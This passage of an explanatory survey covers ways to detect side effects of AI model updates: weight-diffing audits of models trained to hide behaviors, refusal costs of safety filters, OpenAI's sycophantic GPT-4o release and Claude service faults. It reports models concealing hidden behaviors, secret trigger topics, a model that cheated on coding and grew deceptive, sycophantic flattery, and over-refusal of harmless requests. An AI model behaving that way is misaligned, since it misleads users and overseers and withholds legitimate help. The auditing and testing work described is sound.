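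This is a good check of the method, but a developer could have learned the same thing by running MMLU. The method would be most useful for side effects that no benchmark covers, where the evidence is weaker. For emergent misalignment, the paper reports 68.2 percent accuracy in its results but 50 percent in its introduction. The results also give 68.2 percent recall and 100 percent precision. With 100 percent precision, accuracy can equal recall only if every test case was a real side effect, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent. In a test on ordinary instruction training, MNEME scored 92.9 percent, while GPT-4o scored 94.1 percent by guessing from the subject of the training, without looking inside either model.

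### Reading the change in the weights

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at ICML 2026, compares the weights themselves. Let D be the difference between a weight matrix after and before fine-tuning. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, writes it as a sum of simple matrices in order of size:

D = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a product of two vectors, like a ROME edit. The method keeps only the first term, adds it to the base model and questions the resulting model. The hope is that the first term holds the main behavior the model learned, and that the later terms hold its training to conceal that behavior.

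The test models came from *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, trained not to admit to it. GPT-5 read 15 answers from each model's truncated version and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a forum post about the same method, reports that at least one guess was right for 85 to 98 percent of the models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. For models that had learned from sample conversations, the figure was 18 to 38 percent, no better than the roughly 40 percent that ordinary prompting achieves.

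The post suggests that the gap may arise because the method undoes the concealment and lets the model describe itself, which helps only if the model has learned a description. Before the training in concealment, the document-trained models confessed 59 percent of the time and the other models 10.5 percent. The method also suits models with a single hidden behavior. On a model with 52 trained biases, the first term revealed none, and the first three terms led to three correct guesses out of ten.

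In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a modified model describe its own change. The test models brought up a secret topic only when the prompt contained a trigger code. Their answers about the topic scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy with the add-on, compared with 1.21 without it. But an add-on trained for this task did not work on models trained on news stories. It had also learned to answer only one question, "What topic were you trained on?", which only makes sense if there is one topic to report.

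### From an internal difference to a behavioral one

Two models can differ internally and still behave identically. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles the unit's activation but leaves the network's output the same for every input. More realistically, an activation can shift in a direction that later layers barely use.

Researchers therefore intervene on a feature to see whether it affects behavior. When Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers, and when they subtracted it from misaligned models, those models became less misaligned. Jacob and Santiago trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to make the chat model less likely to use the word "concerns". They tested this in a hybrid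 of the two versions, which continued a certain greeting with "or concerns" 42 percent of the time before they added the feature and 2 percent after.

Such experiments show that a feature can cause a behavior at the strength the researchers chose. Researchers still have to sample the modified model's answers to learn whether it shows that behavior in use, but they have a better idea of what to ask. In one model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, the toxic persona feature was more active, which correctly pointed to a change in behavior. The model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but other tests found that it had become more deceptive.

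### Test models that are too easy to read

Most of the models in these studies learned one thing from uniform examples, which Minder and colleagues argue makes them unrealistically easy to read. If every example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time, even on unrelated text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. *AuditBench* gives a similar warning about its own models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) trained three harmless quirks into models in seven different ways and concludes that the training method strongly affects how well such models can be interpreted.

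The objection applies mainly to claims about broad training. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 similar examples is much like the ones in these studies, so it should show a strong trace. But when Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, their agent could no longer reliably identify even the general subject of the fine-tuning. Two of the three models still learned most of the false facts they were meant to learn. A developer who mixes in other data to limit side effects may therefore remove the trace without removing the trained behavior.

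## Updates to deployed assistants: a safety filter and the GPT-4o release of April 2025

Companies that run assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude change them often, and a side effect that testing misses can reach millions of people within days. Some changes, such as adding a safety filter, don't change the model's weights. A filter only blocks certain requests or answers, so its side effects are the harmless requests it blocks and the computing time it adds.

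### What a filter costs harmless users

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built for Claude. One classifier checks the user's prompt, another checks the answer as Claude writes it, and either can stop the exchange. An early prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for normal use. The researchers tested a later version, designed to block content about chemical weapons, on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model.

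Anthropic described the refusal rate as "not statistically significantly higher" with the filter. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the error bars treat the two refusal rates as if they came from separate samples. If Claude alone refused 2 percent of the 5,000 conversations, the totals would be about 100 and 119, a gap that chance could easily produce between separate samples. But a filter can only add refusals, so if both totals come from the same answers, the filter caused all 19 extra refusals. The relevant question is how high the filter's true rate of added refusals could be. The 95 percent upper limit is about 0.56 percent, which is within a margin of 1 percentage point but not half a point.

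Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. A probe reads Claude's internal activations in every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Anthropic ran the system for a month as a shadow deployment, in which a filter judges live traffic without acting on its verdicts. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. The table compares it with earlier designs:

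| System | Added computing cost, relative to the previous filters | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous filters | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says the filter adds roughly 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. It also reports an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but the 0.38 comes from the 2025 chemical weapons filter. Compared with the previous filters in the table, the drop is about a third, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Anthropic calls the 0.05 percent a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the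 refused queries were presumably harmful, so the filter may refuse harmless queries slightly less often than the figure suggests.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Refusal rates on general traffic are low partly because most people never ask about topics near the filter's subject. Suppose 1 query in 200 is about chemistry or biology, and all the refusals fall on those queries. If the assistant refuses 0.05 percent of all queries, it refuses 10 percent of those about chemistry or biology.

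Sharma and colleagues found that wrongly blocked requests rose more noticeably for chemistry-related queries than for general traffic. They had decided in advance that refusals could rise by at most 0.5 points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat and 5 points on OR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse because they look harmful. Within those limits, they chose the classifier thresholds that caught as many harmful requests as possible. Because they tuned the thresholds on these prompts, the limits may not hold on new ones.

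Two filters can also refuse ordinary conversations equally often but differ on borderline ones. When Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and two ordinary classifiers to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat conversations, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

Recent models still vary widely on such requests. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked several models to screen 200 biological sequences, 100 of them stand-ins for toxins and 100 for harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of the harmless ones, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The study's error rates cover only the sequences that a model agreed to assess, so a developer who looked only at those rates would miss the refusals. These are different models, so the counts don't show what any particular safety patch did.

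Counting refusals can also miss the effect of a filter that hands requests to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes such a filter on Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, it sent flagged prompts to the less capable Opus 4.8, so users got an answer, but possibly a worse one. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, therefore scores Fable 5 twice, once with refusals counted as wrong and once with those questions passed to Opus 5. The comparison shows that nearly all the refusals were on questions about biologics, which a single average over all the chemistry questions would have hidden.

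### A one-sided test for refusals

Refusing fewer harmless requests than before is not a problem for a patched assistant, so the developer only has to rule out an increase larger than an acceptable margin. A non-inferiority test is enough for this. The patch passes if the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the increase in the refusal rate is below the margin. A patch that did nothing would also pass, so the developer has to test separately that the assistant now refuses the requests it should.

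Suppose the patch is a filter and the margin is half a percentage point. If the test uses 600 harmless borderline prompts, the filter passes only if it blocks none of them. A filter whose true rate of blocking such prompts is 1 in 1,000 would fail 45 percent of the time. With 1,260 prompts, it could block two and still pass, so it would fail only 13 percent of the time.

Retraining a model can remove refusals as well as add them. Suppose that out of 1,000 border prompts, the patched model newly refuses 30 and newly answers 10. The refusal rate has risen by a net 2 points. The upper bound on the rise is about 3 points, which is within a margin of 5 points but not one of 2.5. Someone should still read the 30 new refusals, because they may all concern the same subject.

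### How OpenAI released a flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

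The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward during training for answers that resembled those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but these tests couldn't show the effect of combining them. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

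Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations, which include tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good, including those on behavior. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version and their reactions were compared with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, said that its behavior felt slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the evaluations required for release measured it either, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance. OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the model,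 a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and user preferences, and training had rewarded the model for earning such ratings. A model that learns to please users will tend to do well on both measures, whether or not its advice is good. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the week of the rollback, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

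OpenAI needed a test that measured sycophancy itself. It meant to change the model's personality, so a test that only detects differences wouldn't have helped. For example, a tester could show both versions the same business plan, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare how much more praise each version gives when the plan is the user's. If that gap is larger in the new version by more than a margin set beforehand, the update fails.

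OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations and treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and promised to announce subtle updates and their known limitations. These rules would have given the testers' unease more weight in April, but they still depend on someone noticing the problem and on OpenAI acting on that person's impression when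 the metrics are favorable.

In August 2025 OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation gets longer. A release test of single questions would miss this weakening, so test conversations have to be as long as those in which users are at risk.

### The same model, worse answers

Users can also get worse answers when nobody has changed the model. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude degraded its answers. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, gives Anthropic's account of them:

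| Fault | What happened | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 0.8% of requests from August 5, and 16% in the worst hour on August 31 |
| Corrupted output | A misconfiguration made unlikely tokens probable, such as Thai characters in English answers | Opus 4 and 4.1 for about three days, Sonnet 4 for about eight |
| Token selection | A compiler bug sometimes removed the most likely token from the choices | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

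The evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting. Willison (2025) quotes a passage that gives one reason: "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A model can write a stray character in the middle of a solution and still reach the right answer and get full marks.

When only some servers are faulty, testing each group of servers separately also takes far fewer questions than testing the service as a whole, because the working servers dilute the drop in accuracy. Suppose misrouted requests fail 10 percentage points more often, and 20 percent of answers switch between right and wrong from one run to the next. On the wrong servers alone, about 160 questions are enough to detect the drop with 80 percent power. If only 0.8 percent of requests go to those servers, the overall drop is 0.08 percentage points, and detecting it takes about 2.5 million questions. If 16 percent do,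 it takes about 6,100.

A user's experience could be much worse than the average because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the faults clustered in particular conversations. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted.

The token-selection bug would have been hard to find by comparing next-token probabilities, because it arose partly in the later step that uses those probabilities to choose a token. To save time, the program used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and for some batch sizes this method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. A workaround from December 2024 hid the bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

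Diagnosis took weeks because the three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. When complaints rose on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with a routine change made that day to how the company distributed requests among servers. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page, marks the problem as resolved on September 17, six weeks after the first fault began.

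Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a check for unexpected characters and switched to an exact method of selecting tokens. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time. His criticism is fair in the case of the token-selection bug, because comparing the approximate method with an exact one on many sets of probabilities would have tested that step directly. However, a bug that depended on the surrounding operations might still have gone undetected.

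### Three product changes in 2026

A similar episode followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The company had confirmed that the systems running the model itself were unaffected.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium because long waits made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits, and it judged the shorter waits worth the loss in quality. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

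On March 26, engineers made Claude Code delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code then kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the bug before release. A simulated conversation that runs without a break would never trigger it, however many turns the conversation has.

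On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude's system prompt to write at most 25 words between tool calls and keep most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. Engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed the instruction on April 20. The original tests had evidently not included the affected tasks, so running them longer would probably not have helped.

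Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt. Changes that might reduce quality will also have waiting periods and a gradual release.

### Testing before release and watching afterwards

Testing before release harms no users, and the tester can choose prompts likely to expose a problem. But it covers only the problems the tester thought of, on the systems the tester used. A staged release gives the update to a small random share of users while the others keep the old version. The two groups use the assistant at the same time, so a holiday or a news event affects both, whereas it could distort a comparison of this week's complaints with last week's.

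Real traffic is also far larger than any test set. A test with 3,000 samples would probably miss a fault that affects 1 conversation in 10,000. If an assistant has ten million conversations a day, releasing the update to 1 percent of them would produce about ten cases a day, but someone still has to recognize them. OpenAI's A/B test was in effect a small staged release, and the sycophantic model passed it because users' reactions didn't reveal the fault.

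Shadow deployment works well for a filter, which can classify a conversation without affecting it. It is less useful for a new model, because the user's next message responds to the old model's reply.

Of these methods, only live monitoring can catch a fault that begins without a release, much as the Claude routing error grew when Anthropic redistributed requests. *Exstill* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors its Astra model for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers use it with tools, which OpenAI says takes significant compute. Companies can save money by running an expensive classifier only on what a cheap one flags, but the expensive one then can't catch what the cheap one misses.

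Repeated tests also need the same machines each time. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents, at six levels of computing resources while keeping the Claude model, software and tasks the same. Success rates rose as the agent got more resources. A developer who upgraded the test machines between two versions could mistake this gain for an improvement in the model, or fail to notice that the new version was worse.

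### Regression tests for customers and agents

Companies that build products on someone else's model can't control when it changes, but they can test it against their own needs. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that these companies write down what the model must do, group the tests by risk, and hold back an update that falls short in any group, even if its average score improves. For a coding assistant, the rules might require that 95 percent of database functions pass their tests and that every structured output have the correct format.

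They tried this on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times by hand. Database and authentication functions stayed fairly stable, while structured output varied more. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one of them the next. They take this as a sign that the provider changed something without announcing it, but ordinary sampling could explain a single failure just as well. Even if a prompt passes all five runs, its failure rate could plausibly be as high as 45 percent, so the trial can't show that a model always meets a requirement. The researchers call the trial exploratory and say they chose their thresholds by intuition.

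Agents are harder to test because each run can involve many steps. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) defines a regression as a drop in the success rate of more than a set margin, and allows a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. The inconclusive verdict keeps developers from treating a lack of evidence as a pass.

Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in success rate with 90 percent power takes about 100 runs per scenario. The standard formula gives this number if the old version succeeds 90 percent of the time and the developer knows that rate exactly. If the developer has to estimate the rate too, each version needs about 214 runs, or about 420 if the old version succeeds only half the time. Bhardwaj estimates that 50 scenarios at 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000, assuming $5 to $15 per run.

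To save money, the method stops testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which reduced the number of runs by 78 percent in the experiments. It also compares "fingerprints" of the runs, which include details such as which tools the agent used and how it reasoned. Comparing fingerprints detected changes 86 percent of the time in an experiment where pass-or-fail results detected none. But a different fingerprint shows only that the agent works differently, and it may work just as well. The experiments covered three scenarios and five models, and their 7,605 runs cost $227 in total, or about 3 cents each. The agents were much simpler than the ones in the cost estimate.

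Developers who can't rerun every test can start with those most likely to fail. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) groups related tests on which the old version mostly succeeded or mostly failed. It then runs a few tests from each group on the new version and uses the agent's logs to predict which groups the new version does worse on. This found the affected groups sooner than checking them in random order. The paper tries the method only on agents that fix reported software bugs, where a patch either passes its tests or doesn't. Flattery in an assistant has no such clear pass or fail, so the developer would first need a reliable way to score it.
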